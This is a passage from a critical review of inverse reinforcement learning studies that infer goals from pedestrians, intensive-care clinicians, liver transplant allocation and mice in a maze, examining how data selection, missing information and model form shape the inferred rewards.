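In most pedestrian studies, researchers judge a reward model by how well it predicts movement, but the virtual room experiment shows that this test can reveal little about the reward. Zhang and colleagues also tried a model with fixed rewards. It gave a value of 1 to each thing in the instructions (−1 for obstacles) and 0 to everything else, and estimated only the discount factors. Its average error in walking direction was 17.7, 27.7, 30.0 and 29.8 degrees in the four tasks, compared with 17.9, 27.4, 27.0 and 27.7 degrees when the rewards were estimated too. In the first two tasks, then, estimating how much each student cared about the path and the obstacles made almost no difference to the predictions.

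*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) shows the reverse case, where predictions improve while the reward stays much the same. It uses records of 52 people playing a simulated road-crossing game. Standard IRL, which assumes that people plan to the end, gave the player's actual move the highest probability 54.9% of the time in held-out episodes. Kim and colleagues kept a single reward but mixed policies that plan two, three, five or ten steps ahead, in proportions that depend on the situation, which raised accuracy to 64.7%. Accuracy was 61.7% when the proportions could vary only between episodes.

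The rewards recovered by standard IRL and by the new model had an average correlation of 0.75. Refitting either model with another random seed gave correlations of 0.80 to 0.85, so changing the planning assumption altered the reward only slightly more than changing the seed did. Most of the gain in accuracy must therefore have come from the new planning assumption.

A model that copied the players' actions, with no reward function, did better still, at 68.9%. Even a simple rule based on time to collision assigned the recorded moves a higher probability than any reward model did, although its success rate at crossing was much further from the players'. A high score therefore does not show that a model needs a reward function, let alone several. To support several reward classes, a mixture or switching model would have to outperform single-reward models with equally flexible planning. Otherwise,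 a player who looks ten steps ahead on an empty road and two steps ahead near a car could easily appear to have changed goals.

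## Clinicians treating intensive-care patients

Intensive-care staff record vital signs, laboratory results and treatments around the clock. Most IRL studies of their decisions use MIMIC, an openly available database from one Boston hospital. Most also fit a single reward function to all clinicians, or compare patient groups that the researchers defined in advance. A few models allow several rewards or a reward that drifts, but their results are hard to interpret because clinicians act on information that isn't in the database.

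### From a bedside chart to states and actions

Low blood pressure (hypotension) is a common example. Staff can give fluid through a vein, give a vasopressor (a drug that narrows the blood vessels), do both, or wait. To fit a reward function, researchers turn thousands of such cases into rows, each containing a state, an action and the next state.

Researchers first have to choose which patients to include. *Extracting Expert's Goals by What-if Interpretable Modeling* (2021) covers 9,404 stays in the MIMIC database by adults who received at least two treatments in their first 72 hours. *Identifying Decision Points for Safe and Interpretable Reinforcement Learning in Hypotension Treatment* (2021) uses 11,739 patient records from the same version of MIMIC. *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care* (Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues, 2024) uses a newer version and includes 4,488 hypotension patients identified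 by their diagnostic codes. The first study's two-treatment requirement excludes patients whose clinicians saw a low blood pressure reading and decided to wait, although waiting is one of the choices that the reward should explain.

The time step can change the apparent order of events. Suppose a patient's pressure falls at 10:05, a nurse starts fluid at 10:15, and the pressure is normal by 10:40. If each row of data records the average pressure over two hours, the row for this period will show almost normal pressure and a dose of fluid. The model is then fitted to data in which clinicians give fluid to people who don't seem to need it.

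Charts also have gaps. Bovenzi and colleagues filled them by carrying the last measurement forward until the next one. Before the first measurement, they used a "normal" value that physicians had recommended. This hides that nobody had ordered the test, which may reflect what the clinician suspected.

They then sorted all the measurements into 200 clusters, which served as the states. A patient whose pressure has been falling for hours can share a cluster with one who is recovering. Such mixing can distort what a model learns: *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) reports that states containing unlike patients bias the learned treatment policies towards inaction. (Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages organs.)

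The four action options also lose detail, because they treat a small and a large dose of vasopressor as the same decision and leave out every other treatment. Bovenzi and colleagues list boluses of epinephrine where other studies list fluid. This may be a slip, since epinephrine is itself a vasopressor.

Even with the rows fixed, the form of the reward function can reverse the conclusion. *Extracting Expert's Goals by What-if Interpretable Modeling* compares a reward that is a straight line in each measurement with one that can follow a curve. The curved version gives low systolic pressure a low reward, as expected from clinicians treating hypotension. The straight-line version implies that clinicians prefer lower pressure. Medical knowledge exposes this mistake, but there would be no such check for a reward class that nobody had described before.

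### A consensus reward, refitted without the outliers

Bovenzi and colleagues wanted to find decisions that most clinicians would consider poor, without judging them by whether the patient survived. They fitted one reward function to the hypotension patients and another to 6,224 sepsis patients. For each decision, they compared the expected reward of the next state under the treatment given and under the best available treatment.

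Suppose fluid would lead to an expected reward of 0.4 and waiting to 0.1. A clinician who waits falls short by 0.3. If the other two decisions in the stay match the best option, the average shortfall is 0.1. The published score is

C = exp(−average shortfall)

written as a geometric mean, which gives 0.90 here. The researchers removed the half of the stays with the worst scores and fitted the reward again. They removed whole stays, including any good decisions in them, on the theory that a stay with a few known poor decisions probably contains others.

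The score measures only one step ahead, so a treatment whose benefit comes later can count as an error. It also requires the probability of each next state for 800 combinations of state and treatment, including some where staff rarely choose that treatment. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) describes a sepsis model affected by such gaps. It recommended milder treatment for the sickest patients, and could not learn the danger of this because the records lacked severe cases that staff had left untreated.

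For hypotension, when refitting changed a state's reward, the reward rose more often than it fell. The sepsis rewards changed in both directions and varied a lot between the two fits in every run. The sepsis fits started from random weights and the hypotension fits from equal ones, which may explain part of the difference between the two conditions.

After refitting, the 25 states with the highest hypotension reward had an average mean blood pressure of 69 mmHg, which is oddly lower than the 76 mmHg in the 25 states with the lowest reward. A few extreme clusters may be responsible, since pressure varied widely among the low-reward states. When Bovenzi and colleagues kept only 20% of stays instead of half, the average pressure in the low-reward states fell to 47 mmHg, which makes more medical sense. But the average heart rate in the high-reward states then rose from 77 to 103 beats per minute,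 which is above the normal range. They write that their trends persist across these settings, but what the reward favours clearly depends on how many stays they keep.

They also report that Black patients would gain more than White patients from consensus treatment. They attribute this result to sepsis in the introduction, but to hypotension in the results and discussion, where they state that it did not recur in sepsis. The gap is 0.0098 on a reward scale from −1 to 1 (p = 0.026), based on 349 Black and 3,843 White patients. The gap between single and married patients is larger, at 0.0138.

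This is weak evidence of unequal care. The researchers ran eight tests, comparing four patient attributes in each of two conditions, and the overall p-value for race was 0.036. A standard correction for eight tests would require a p-value below about 0.006, and only marital status meets that threshold. The gain is measured in units of the learned reward, not survival or recovery, and the comparison does not adjust for how ill the patients were. Among hypotension patients, the model was no more likely to remove the stays of Black patients than those of White patients.

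### Error, a different goal or an unrecorded fact

The removed stays were not associated with death in hospital in either condition (p = 0.29 for hypotension and 0.51 for sepsis). Bovenzi and colleagues point out that death is a crude measure, so the decisions could still have been errors. But the clinicians might instead have had other priorities or known something that the database does not contain.

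Two of the same researchers later started from the opposite assumption, that clinicians are experts and the record is incomplete. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) give an example in which doctors always choose treatment A for the 25% of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B for everyone else. If the database omits blood pressure, ordinary IRL infers that B is better and that a quarter of the decisions are mistakes. The consensus method would tend to remove those decisions.

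A mixture model would make a different mistake by splitting doctors who all have the same goal into classes with different preferences. Suppose each patient receives ten treatments while their blood pressure stays on the same side of the threshold. For a patient who receives A every time, a single policy that chooses A with probability 0.25 gives a likelihood of about one in a million. A mixture in which a quarter of doctors always choose A and the rest always choose B gives 0.25. The mixture would also fit held-out patients much better.

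Benac and colleagues tried to measure how much information might be missing. They fit one reward to all stays and freeze it, then allow each stay n its own adjustment:

rₙ(x,a) = r(x,a) + Σₖ κ(x, μₖ) zₙ(k,a)

Here x is the recorded state, and κ is close to 1 when x is near a reference point μₖ and close to 0 when x is far from it. The numbers zₙ raise or lower the reward of a treatment near each reference point. The fit keeps these numbers as small as possible while still explaining the clinicians' choices, and their total size measures how much the shared reward leaves unexplained. In simulations, this size was 1.2 when the record omitted one yes-or-no fact and 2.7 when it omitted two independent ones.

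They then fitted the model to hypotension decisions in MIMIC-IV, hiding some of the recorded measurements on purpose.

| Information given to the model | Agreement with one shared reward | Agreement with adjustments | Size of adjustments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |
| Time and weakly predictive measurements | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| All recorded measurements | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |

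The clinicians and their goals are the same in every row. Restoring the hidden measurements cut the apparent differences between stays by more than half, so missing information can look like a difference in goals. The remaining difference of 5.63 could come from bedside observations that nobody entered, real differences in priorities, or noise. The model cannot separate these because its formula effectively gives every stay its own reward function. The agreement of around 90% does not show that the model can predict treatments, because the adjustments for each stay come from the treatments given in that stay.

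Linking decisions to the clinicians who made them would help distinguish unusual priorities from unrecorded facts about patients. A clinician with unusual priorities should depart from the consensus with many patients, whereas an unrecorded fact should affect the same patient's treatment from one shift to the next. Bovenzi and colleagues do not make this comparison.

### Agreement of 99.7% and what it leaves open

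An early study of mechanical ventilation shows that a high agreement rate can provide little information about the reward. Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, used 707 MIMIC admissions in which ventilated patients received the sedative propofol. They excluded patients who spent less than a day on the ventilator or did not leave hospital successfully. Each action specified whether the patient was on or off the ventilator and one of four sedation levels. They filled in measurements to get one row every ten minutes.

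The reward had seven weights, including ones for stable vital signs and time on the ventilator. The researchers compared the policy from the learned weights with one from equal weights and three from random weights. The table shows two of the seven weights and how often each policy agreed with clinicians on the test admissions.

| Reward | Weight on staying off the ventilator | Weight on staying on it | Agreement on ventilation | Agreement on sedation |
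| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learned | 0.12 | 0.28 | 99.7% | 54.2% |
| Equal weights | 0.14 | 0.14 | 99.6% | 53.9% |
| Random 1 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 45.7% | 51.0% |
| Random 2 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 35.5% | 39.1% |
| Random 3 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 34.9% | 54.1% |

Yu and colleagues are surprised that the learned weights differ a lot from equal weights even though the two resulting policies perform alike. They still conclude that doctors give priority to keeping vital signs stable and avoiding extra hours on the ventilator. The learned policy's agreement with clinicians cannot support that conclusion, because the equal-weight policy agrees with them practically as well.

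The ventilation figure is also easy to achieve without a reward function. The 141 test admissions supplied about 1,065 ten-minute rows each, so if staff connect and disconnect a patient once per admission, a rule that always leaves the ventilator as it is will be right 99.8% of the time.

The comparison rules out some rewards, since the random weights did much worse. In both successful policies, the weight on staying on the ventilator is at least as large as the weight on staying off, and in the other three it is smaller. We may learn little more than that from the ventilation results. The published formula adds the term for staying on the ventilator instead of subtracting it. If the code follows the formula, the large learned weight means that clinicians prefer to keep patients ventilated, the opposite of the published interpretation.

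The sedation results are another reason to doubt the learned reward. The learned policy matched 44.5% of sedation decisions for patients whom staff intubated once and weaned successfully, and 63.4% for patients who needed more than one intubation. The researchers treat the first group as examples of expert care and the second as examples of wrong decisions. They suggest that expert rewards are harder to learn, but a reward that fits the supposed errors better than the expert care is a poor description of expert goals.

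Comparing policies by the reward they earn may not distinguish their objectives. *Identifying Decision Points for Safe and Interpretable Reinforcement Learning in Hypotension Treatment* used three hand-written rewards, one based on blood pressure and urine output, one on estimated risk of death, and one on survival alone. The resulting policies earned similar rewards.

### Groups of patients defined in advance

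In *Identifying Differential Patient Care Through Inverse Intent Inference*, Jeong, Nayak and colleagues (2024) set out to learn whether clinicians pursue different goals for different patients with sepsis. They assembled 9,306 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-IV and records of 54,594 patients from Mass General Brigham, a network of 12 hospitals in New England. The MIMIC data are hourly, from 24 hours before the presumed onset of sepsis to 48 hours after, and include 25 possible actions that combine five levels of fluid with five levels of vasopressor.

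They plan to learn a treatment policy from one group of patients, apply it to the records of another, and measure how far the actual treatment departs from the policy. The groups would differ in gender, ethnicity, insurance or the treatment guidelines in force at the time.

The paper mentions discovering clinicians' subgoals as an aim but reports none, and it leaves measured comparisons between groups to future work. Its only fitted results come from behavioural cloning, which predicts treatments directly without a reward function. The model scored 0.83 at predicting the treatment category, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For inverse reinforcement learning, the researchers plan to base the reward on outcomes such as death and dangerously low blood pressure, which would partly assume the clinicians' intent instead of inferring it.

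Jeong and colleagues plot the doses that different groups received. Women tended to get less vasopressor than men, and treatment patterns differed between racial groups. These plots do not adjust for severity of illness, and a difference in dose does not by itself show that clinicians had different goals.

### Several rewards, and a reward that drifts

*Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (Islam, 2026) applied a mixture model, EM-EDM, and a switching model, THEMES, to three clinical datasets. THEMES divides each trajectory into coherent stretches, then learns policies for them.

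Islam judges the models by how well they predict held-out actions. THEMES predicted them better than all the single-reward and hierarchical methods in the comparison, which is good evidence that one fixed policy is too simple for these records. But missing information would also give a model with several rewards an advantage, as in the blood pressure example. If the cuts between stretches follow changes in the patient's condition, a new stretch may mean that the patient got sicker rather than that the clinician's goal changed.

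The dissertation gives a fuller test of the mixture model with students who used a probability tutor. They chose whether to solve each problem alone, work through it with the tutor, or see the solution. Islam kept 53 of 128 students, mainly those whose ranking improved or stayed high. The mixture predicted 79.5% of their choices, compared with 73.7% for a single-reward model. It also did better on new students, with 74.5% against 66.9% when Islam fitted both models to 24 students from 2021 and tested them on 29 from 2022. The number of classes was less stable, at four for all 53 students and five for the 24, even though a smaller group would not normally need more.

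Goals can also drift over years. Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Contextual Bandits*, studied how US transplant services matched livers with waiting patients, in records from 1995 to 2020. This is a decision outside intensive care, but it gives one of the best outside checks on any clinical reward. They modelled the probability of choosing patient a at time t as

p(a) ∝ exp(α Σᵢ ρₜ(i) xᵢ(a))

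where the xᵢ are eight features of the patient and the match, such as age and blood type mismatch, and the ρₜ(i) are weights that can change gradually from one decision to the next. The model treats the next organ as independent of the present choice, so it needs no discounted future, and this removes much of the usual ambiguity in the reward.

In 2000, the least important features were creatinine, which reflects kidney function, and INR, which measures how slowly blood clots. Both became more important after the MELD score, which relies heavily on them, was introduced in 2002 to rank patients by severity. Their importance fell later in the decade as more patients received exceptions to the score, and rose again from 2015, when officials capped those exceptions. The model was not given the dates of these policy changes.

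The results do not fit the policy history perfectly. Bilirubin is also part of MELD, but its weight did not rise until 2008, and Hüyük and colleagues proposed an explanation only after seeing this result. The changes may also reflect staff following new allocation rules rather than changing their own priorities. The researchers do not claim that the method identifies anyone's real intentions.

Likmeta and colleagues divided the record of water releases at Lake Como into periods with separate rewards. Hüyük and colleagues also tested a version of this approach on a simulated decision-maker whose preferences changed abruptly. With five periods, the approach had an average error of 0.29, compared with 0.26 for a single fixed reward and 0.15 for their gradual model. They suggest that fitting each period separately leaves too little data for each reward.

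### A second hospital

Dependence on data from one hospital is a general problem in this field. *State of the Art of Machine Learning–Enabled Clinical Decision Support* reviews six papers on intensive-care treatment decisions, two of which use IRL. All six use data from US hospitals, and five use MIMIC.

Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, did apply a learned reward at another hospital, though they learned it differently. They used a language model to grade each MIMIC patient's stay from the discharge summary, on a scale from 1 (rapid deterioration and death) to 5 (good recovery). On a sample of 150 summaries, the model's grades agreed with those of clinicians about as well as the clinicians agreed with one another. The researchers then fitted a reward function that gives better-graded stays a higher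 total reward.

The researchers fitted a version of the reward to the measurements available in both databases and applied it unchanged to 4,404 patients in Amsterdam. Its totals were still related to survival and recovery in much the same way. This is a weaker replication than learning a new reward from the Dutch records and comparing the two. It also concerns a hindsight judgement of how a stay went, not what clinicians wanted when they chose a treatment.

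Islam's prediction results hold across three clinical datasets, but this does not show that the same reward classes appear in each. Jeong and colleagues already have sepsis records from two hospital systems, so they could run a stricter test by fitting a separate model to each.

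## Mice in a labyrinth: models fitted to short selected runs

A camera under a small maze can record nearly everything a mouse does there, whereas hospital databases leave out much of what clinicians know. Several groups have fitted reward models to one such recording. The earliest models used only a small selection of short, similar runs, and that selection probably shaped the reward classes as much as the models did.

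### A night in the maze

In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* (2021), Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues connected a mouse's cage to a dark maze through an open tunnel and left the mouse alone for seven hours. The maze branched like a tree through 63 T-junctions to 64 dead ends, for a total of 127 nodes. A port at one dead end released a drop of water when the mouse poked its nose in, then no more for 90 seconds.

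Ten mice had gone without water for most of a day and could drink only at the port. Ten others had water in their cage, and Rosenberg and colleagues switched off the port for them. The researchers left one of these unrestricted mice out of their analysis because it hardly entered the maze.

All ten restricted mice found the port within 2,000 seconds. After about ten drinks they could navigate to it efficiently, and late in the night about three quarters of their trips from the entrance to the port took the shortest, six-step route.

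Rosenberg and colleagues also described the behaviour without a reward model. They counted a direct walk to the port as drinking, a direct walk to the exit as leaving, and everything else in the maze as exploring. By this definition, the restricted mice spent 84% of their time in the maze exploring, and the unrestricted mice spent 95%. The restricted mice began about half of their visits by exploring, and they went on to explore after about 90% of their drinks.

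Much of this exploring followed simple habits. The mice preferred going forward to turning back, and tended to alternate left and right turns. A simulated mouse with four turning biases like these searched the maze about 87% as efficiently as the real mice. The biases were almost the same in thirsty and sated mice. A model of exploration may therefore need to include the direction a mouse came from more than the places it prefers.

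### Goal maps with changing weights

Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, wanted a reward function that could change as a mouse drank or grew tired. Their model, dynamic IRL, builds the reward for being at place s at time t from K reward maps, which they call goal maps:

r(s,t) = Σₖ αₖ(t) uₖ(s)

Here uₖ(s) is the value of place s on map k, and αₖ(t) is the weight of that map at time t. If the weight on a "water" map falls while the weight on a "home" map rises, the reward shifts gradually from one place to the other. All maps can be active at once, unlike the classes in a switching model.

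The time t is the number of seconds since the mouse entered the maze, and each map has one weight curve shared by all runs. The policy for each second is the usual softmax, computed as if the reward at that second were permanent, so a modelled mouse that is about to lose interest in water does not plan for that change.

The fit starts from random maps and weights. It holds the weights fixed and adjusts the maps to make the recorded actions more probable, with a small penalty on large map values. It then holds the maps fixed and adjusts the weights, with a penalty for abrupt changes:

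Σ (αₖ(t) − αₖ(t−1))² / 2σ²

These two steps alternate until the estimates settle. For the restricted mice, σ was 0.25. A jump of 1 in one second therefore lowers the log-likelihood by 8, while the same change spread evenly over eight seconds lowers it by 1.

Ashwood and colleagues chose K, σ, the discount factor γ and the penalty on the maps by held-out log-likelihood, while also considering how interpretable the results were. This gave γ = 0.7 for the restricted mice and 0.99 for the unrestricted ones. A reward six steps away keeps 12% of its value at γ = 0.7 and 94% at γ = 0.99, so the heights of the two groups' maps are not comparable.

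### Choosing runs that look alike

Ashwood and colleagues treated each visit to the maze, from entrance to exit, as one run and wrote it as a list of locations at one-second intervals. They wanted runs with similar goals and timing because all runs had to share the same weight curves. They measured the edit distance between every two runs, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions or replacements of locations needed to turn one list into the other. For example, a wrong turn of one step adds two locations to a run.

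The researchers then used a clustering algorithm to find dense groups of runs. Two runs counted as neighbours if they were at most three edits apart for the restricted mice, or six for the unrestricted mice. The researchers chose these limits to get about 200 runs from each group of mice. They kept only the largest cluster from each, which contained 200 runs for the restricted mice and 207 for the unrestricted ones. This also removed roughly the first 25 runs of each animal, which suited the researchers because they were not studying learning.

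Every mouse made more than a hundred runs, so fewer than a fifth of the runs were kept. The kept runs make up a much smaller share of the time. The fit used about 4,000 decisions at one per second, or a little over an hour of behaviour, whereas the ten restricted mice spent about 33 hours in the maze in total.

The selection also favoured direct trips to water over exploration. Of the 200 runs from restricted mice, 199 reached the water port within eight steps, whereas about half of the visits in the full recording began with exploring. Edit distance has this effect because two direct trips to the port are nearly identical, while two long explorations rarely are. A thirsty mouse's exploration therefore had little chance of entering the data, however much time the mouse spent on it.

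For the unrestricted mice, any two runs of up to six locations count as neighbours wherever the mice went, because six edits, the limit, are enough to turn one run into the other. Rosenberg and colleagues noticed an unusual number of short visits in this group, lasting 2 to 12 seconds, in which the mouse ran to the central junction, turned round and left. Many of these visits probably ended up in the largest cluster.

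Finally, all runs had to have the same length. Ashwood and colleagues cut the longest quarter of the runs and padded the shorter ones by repeating the home location at the end. They argue that the padding is reasonable because the mice spent over half their time at home, and say that little of it was needed. But a real run ends when the mouse gets home, so any stretch in which a mouse appears to stay there comes largely from the padding.

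### Water, home and a peak near the entrance

For the restricted mice, the held-out log-likelihood levelled off at two maps, one with a large reward at the water port and the other with a large reward at home. Water was more rewarding than home at the start of a run, but home overtook it after about six seconds. A fit with three maps found the water map twice. This is reassuring, because the extra map could have produced a spurious third goal.

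The unrestricted mice's behaviour also yielded a home map. Their other map, which Ashwood and colleagues call "explore", has moderate rewards at many places in the maze, a very low reward at home, and a high peak at one place near the entrance. They chose the name because a mouse following this map would leave home and go into the maze.

A reward for exploration should be spread over the maze, as it is in the paper's illustration of the model, so a peak by the door does not fit it well. Short visits to the central junction would produce such a peak. The selected runs are public, so counting how many go beyond the first junction would test this explanation.

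How the reward is divided into maps is also less certain than the total reward. Suppose the water map gives 1 to the port, the home map gives 1 to home, and both give 0 everywhere else. One can replace them with a map that gives 0.71 to both places and another that gives 0.71 to home and −0.71 to the port.

| Weight on | Early in the run | Late in the run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Water" map | 3 | 1 |
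| "Home" map | 1 | 3 |
| "Both places" map | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| "Home rather than water" map | −1.41 | 1.41 |

Both pairs of maps give the port a reward of 3 early and 1 late, and home the reverse. They also have the same penalties for map size and for changes in weights, so the fitting criterion cannot distinguish between them. Under the first pair, the mouse has two drives that swap strengths, while under the second it has a constant interest in both places and a single preference that shifts. Ashwood and colleagues correct for rescaled and relabelled maps when they test the method on simulated data, but not for this kind of mixing. Mixing could explain the very low value of home on the "explore" map, since subtracting some of the home map from any other map lowers the value of home.

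The fit still seems to find separate peaks in practice. It recovered the original water and home maps from simulated runs. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) refitted dynamic IRL to the selected mouse runs and found that the resulting maps correlated well with reference maps from earlier work. This is good evidence that other researchers can reproduce the maps from the selected runs, but it doesn't show whether the maps hold for other runs. Also, two maps with one tall peak each will correlate strongly whenever the peaks coincide, even if the maps differ everywhere else.

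### Thirsty, tired and exploring

Zhu and colleagues fitted hierarchical inverse Q-learning, their switching model with a Markov chain, to the same selected runs. Each class has its own reward for every action at every node, whereas dynamic IRL has rewards only for places.

For each class, the reward solver in this model counts how often the mice took each action at each node, weighted by the class probabilities from the E step. It then solves a set of linear equations for rewards under which a softmax policy reproduces those frequencies. The model therefore predicts behaviour just as well as a switching model that stores a table of action frequencies for each class instead of a reward function, so the model's held-out score tests the division into classes but not the rewards.

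For the restricted mice, the switching model's held-out log-likelihood rose markedly as the number of classes went from one to four, while that of dynamic IRL hardly changed with more maps. For the unrestricted mice, extra maps did not help dynamic IRL. The switching model scored higher in both groups. Zhu and colleagues plot these scores but do not list the values. The Bayesian information criterion favoured two classes in each group.

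| Mice | Class | Behaviour under its policy | When it is probable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restricted | "Thirsty" | Takes the shortest route to the port | Early in the run |
| Restricted | "Tired" | Goes to the entrance and stays there | Later, with few returns to "thirsty" |
| Unrestricted | "Exploring" | Lingers in the maze | At the start |
| Unrestricted | "Tired" | Goes to the entrance | Later, usually until the end |

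"Thirsty" is a fair name, since the class appears only in mice that had been deprived of water and leads to the only place where they could get it. "Tired" is harder to defend. Rosenberg and colleagues found that mice were most likely to re-enter the maze soon after returning to the cage, and that this tendency fell by a factor of four over the first minute. Every mouse in both groups behaved this way, whereas a tired animal should do the opposite. Padded runs would also make mice appear to stay at the entrance.

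Zhu and colleagues report that the "exploring" class is more likely to give way to "tired" in the next second than to continue. If the probability of continuing is below one half, the class lasts less than two seconds on average each time it occurs. Yet these mice spent 95% of their time in the maze exploring, as Rosenberg and colleagues define it. The fitted class seems to describe the first moments of a short visit, much like the peak near the entrance in dynamic IRL.

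### Smooth change or steps

Zhu and colleagues' model scores higher than dynamic IRL, which they take as a sign that a mouse's goals change in steps rather than smoothly. But the two models also use different reward solvers. In a simulated gridworld, the new solver beat dynamic IRL even with only one reward function, so at least some of its advantage does not come from switching.

The formulas suggest a reason. In dynamic IRL, the reward for the mouse's present place is the same whatever it does next, so it cancels out of the choice. For two neighbouring nodes A and B at the same second of a run,

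log [π(go to B | A) / π(stay | A)] = γ (V(B) − V(A))

log [π(go to A | B) / π(stay | B)] = γ (V(A) − V(B))

The two lines add up to zero, so if a mouse at A is four times as likely to go to B as to stay, a mouse at B must be four times as likely to stay as to go to A. A mouse that moves back and forth between A and B without pausing breaks this rule. Giving each action its own reward removes the constraint, which could help with unrestricted mice in particular.

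The models also treat time differently. Dynamic IRL applies the same weight curves to every run, so it assumes that all mice lose interest in water at the same second after entering. The switching model estimates a separate switch time for each run. Suppose three mice turn for home abruptly at seconds six, seven and eight. The share heading home rises from zero to one third, two thirds and one, which looks gradual although each mouse changed abruptly. Rosenberg and colleagues warn of this effect in averaged learning curves. It also appears in the results of Zhu and colleagues, where the average probability of "thirsty" declines gradually even though the model allows only abrupt switches.

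This shared clock probably limits the model more than the smoothness penalty that Zhu and colleagues blame. The penalty applies once to the shared curve, while the log-likelihood is summed over all 160 training runs. A jump of 1 adds 8 units to the penalty, or 0.05 per run, so even a small improvement in prediction would outweigh it. Jha, Geadah and Pillow (2024), in *Modeling Complex Animal Behavior with Latent State Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, say that the weights in the original fit did show discrete switches. Jha and Pillow, who had helped design dynamic IRL, moved to a switching model partly for this reason.

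Refitting dynamic IRL with time measured from the mouse's arrival at the port would be a simple way to separate the two explanations. If the weights then jump at time zero, the gradual change came from averaging over runs. One could also compare two versions of Zhu and colleagues' solver, one in which the mixture of rewards in each run can drift and one in which it can only jump.

Even a real step may not be a change of goal. The port gives no water for 90 seconds after a drink, and the selected runs last about 20 seconds, so a mouse can drink at most once per run. A mouse with a constant liking for both water and home would go to the port while water was available and then leave. A single reward function could describe this if the state recorded whether the mouse had just drunk. The history-dependent model of Ke and colleagues outperformed models without history on animal data.

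Ashwood and colleagues compared dynamic IRL only with single-reward models that lacked this information. A mouse passes the same junctions in both directions on its way to the port and back, so a fixed policy that depends only on location can do little better than choose at random there. In 200 simulated runs of each model, dynamic IRL reached the port within eight steps 191 times, and neither single-reward model ever did. This gap shows that location alone is not enough to predict the mice's behaviour, but it does not show that their rewards changed.

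### Ten mice treated as one

According to Ashwood and colleagues, dynamic IRL needs more than a hundred runs. Few mice can have made that many similar runs, so the team pooled the animals in each group, and Zhu and colleagues did the same. Pooling gives all ten mice the same reward maps. A mouse that often repeated the standard route also contributes more data than one that varied its route, so the maps reflect the most regular animals more than the others.

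The held-out runs do not correct for this, because they come from the same mice and the selection ensured that most closely resemble some training runs, so a model can score well by learning the common route. Leaving out two whole mice, or scoring the fitted model on visits that the clustering rejected, would have been a harder test of whether the classes describe the animals.

Jha and colleagues name pooling across mice as one of the main limitations of the 2022 model. They fitted their switching model to each restricted mouse separately, using all of its behaviour after the first 20 minutes, an average of 15,000 decisions per animal. The held-out score typically levelled off at about three classes. A water map appeared in every mouse, which supports that class much more strongly than any result from the selected runs. The mice typically spent less than half of their time in the water class.

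The other classes differed between animals. In one group of mice, both remaining maps described distinct patterns of exploration. In the other group, one exploration map dominated and the mice used the third map only occasionally. The pooled fits could not have revealed this division, and they showed no exploration in restricted mice.

The first group also has no class left for going home, although "home" was one of only two classes in the selected runs. But Sheng and colleagues, who allowed three classes, recovered homing, water-seeking and exploration in restricted mice. So "home" may well be real, but its prominence in the early fits is due in large part to selecting short runs that ended at home and to the padding that kept the mice there.

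## Mice in a labyrinth: models fitted to whole recordings

The selected runs left out most of what the mice did, especially exploring. Ke and colleagues instead cut the record of the ten water-restricted mice into 238 trajectories of 500 steps each, without selecting them for similarity. They fitted their switching model, SWIRL, to these trajectories, and Sheng and colleagues later fitted another model, PRISM, to trajectories cut in the same way. Both groups settled on three classes and named them "water", "home" and "explore".

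The longer record is also preprocessed. SWIRL has four actions in the maze (moving inwards or outwards, to the left or right) and none for staying put. Each step seems to represent a visit to a new node rather than a second of time. If so, a mouse that sits at the water port for a minute looks the same in the data as one that leaves at once.

### Switches and rewards that depend on place

In the switching model of Zhu and colleagues, a mouse is equally likely to leave a class wherever it is. SWIRL lets the probability of the next class depend on the mouse's place sₜ as well as its present class:

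P(zₜ₊₁ = j | zₜ = i, sₜ)

Suppose a thirsty mouse is six steps from the port. If it leaves the "water" class with probability 0.05 at every step, it is still in that class when it reaches the port with probability 0.74, and it then stays in the class for another 20 steps on average after drinking. If the probability of leaving is instead 0.01 on the way and 0.9 at the port, the mouse is still in the class when it arrives with probability 0.94, and it usually leaves the class immediately after drinking.

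SWIRL also lets the reward depend on where the mouse has recently been. In the main version, the reward in class z is r_z(sₜ, sₜ₋₁), so being at the port can be worth more to a mouse that has just arrived than to one that was already there. This suits a port that gives no water for 90 seconds after a drink. Sheng and colleagues object that this approach scales badly, since 127 nodes make 16,129 pairs. In this maze, though, only 252 of those pairs can occur as moves, because 126 passages join the nodes and a mouse can take each in either direction.

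Ke and colleagues tested these additions by fitting four versions of SWIRL, with and without each kind of dependence, and one model with a single reward. They treat the version with neither addition as equivalent to Zhu and colleagues' model, and the version with only place-dependent switching as equivalent to the model Nguyen and colleagues fitted to data from Singapore taxis. Both additions raised the held-out log-likelihood, and the version with both scored highest.

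The comparison lacks a model with a single reward that depends on both the mouse's present and previous place. Including one would have shown how much of the gain requires more than one class. The single-reward model that was tested uses only the present place, and the researchers tried SWIRL with two to five classes but not with one.

The benefit of including the mouse's previous location may also have little to do with water. A model with this information can represent the mice's habit of going forward at every junction, whereas the rule about the port affects only one node. SWIRL has to express such habits as rewards, so part of its history-dependent reward may reflect how the mice tend to move.

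A simulation supports the fitting method. The simulated animal alternated between water and home on a grid of 25 places, with a water reward only for entering or leaving the port. Only the full version recovered the rewards accurately, and only the versions with place-dependent switching found the right segments reliably. The full version still did reasonably well after the researchers scrambled 30% of the states and actions in the training data. But the researchers generated the data using the full version's own rules, so its success does not show that real mice follow those rules.

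### What "water", "home" and "explore" contain

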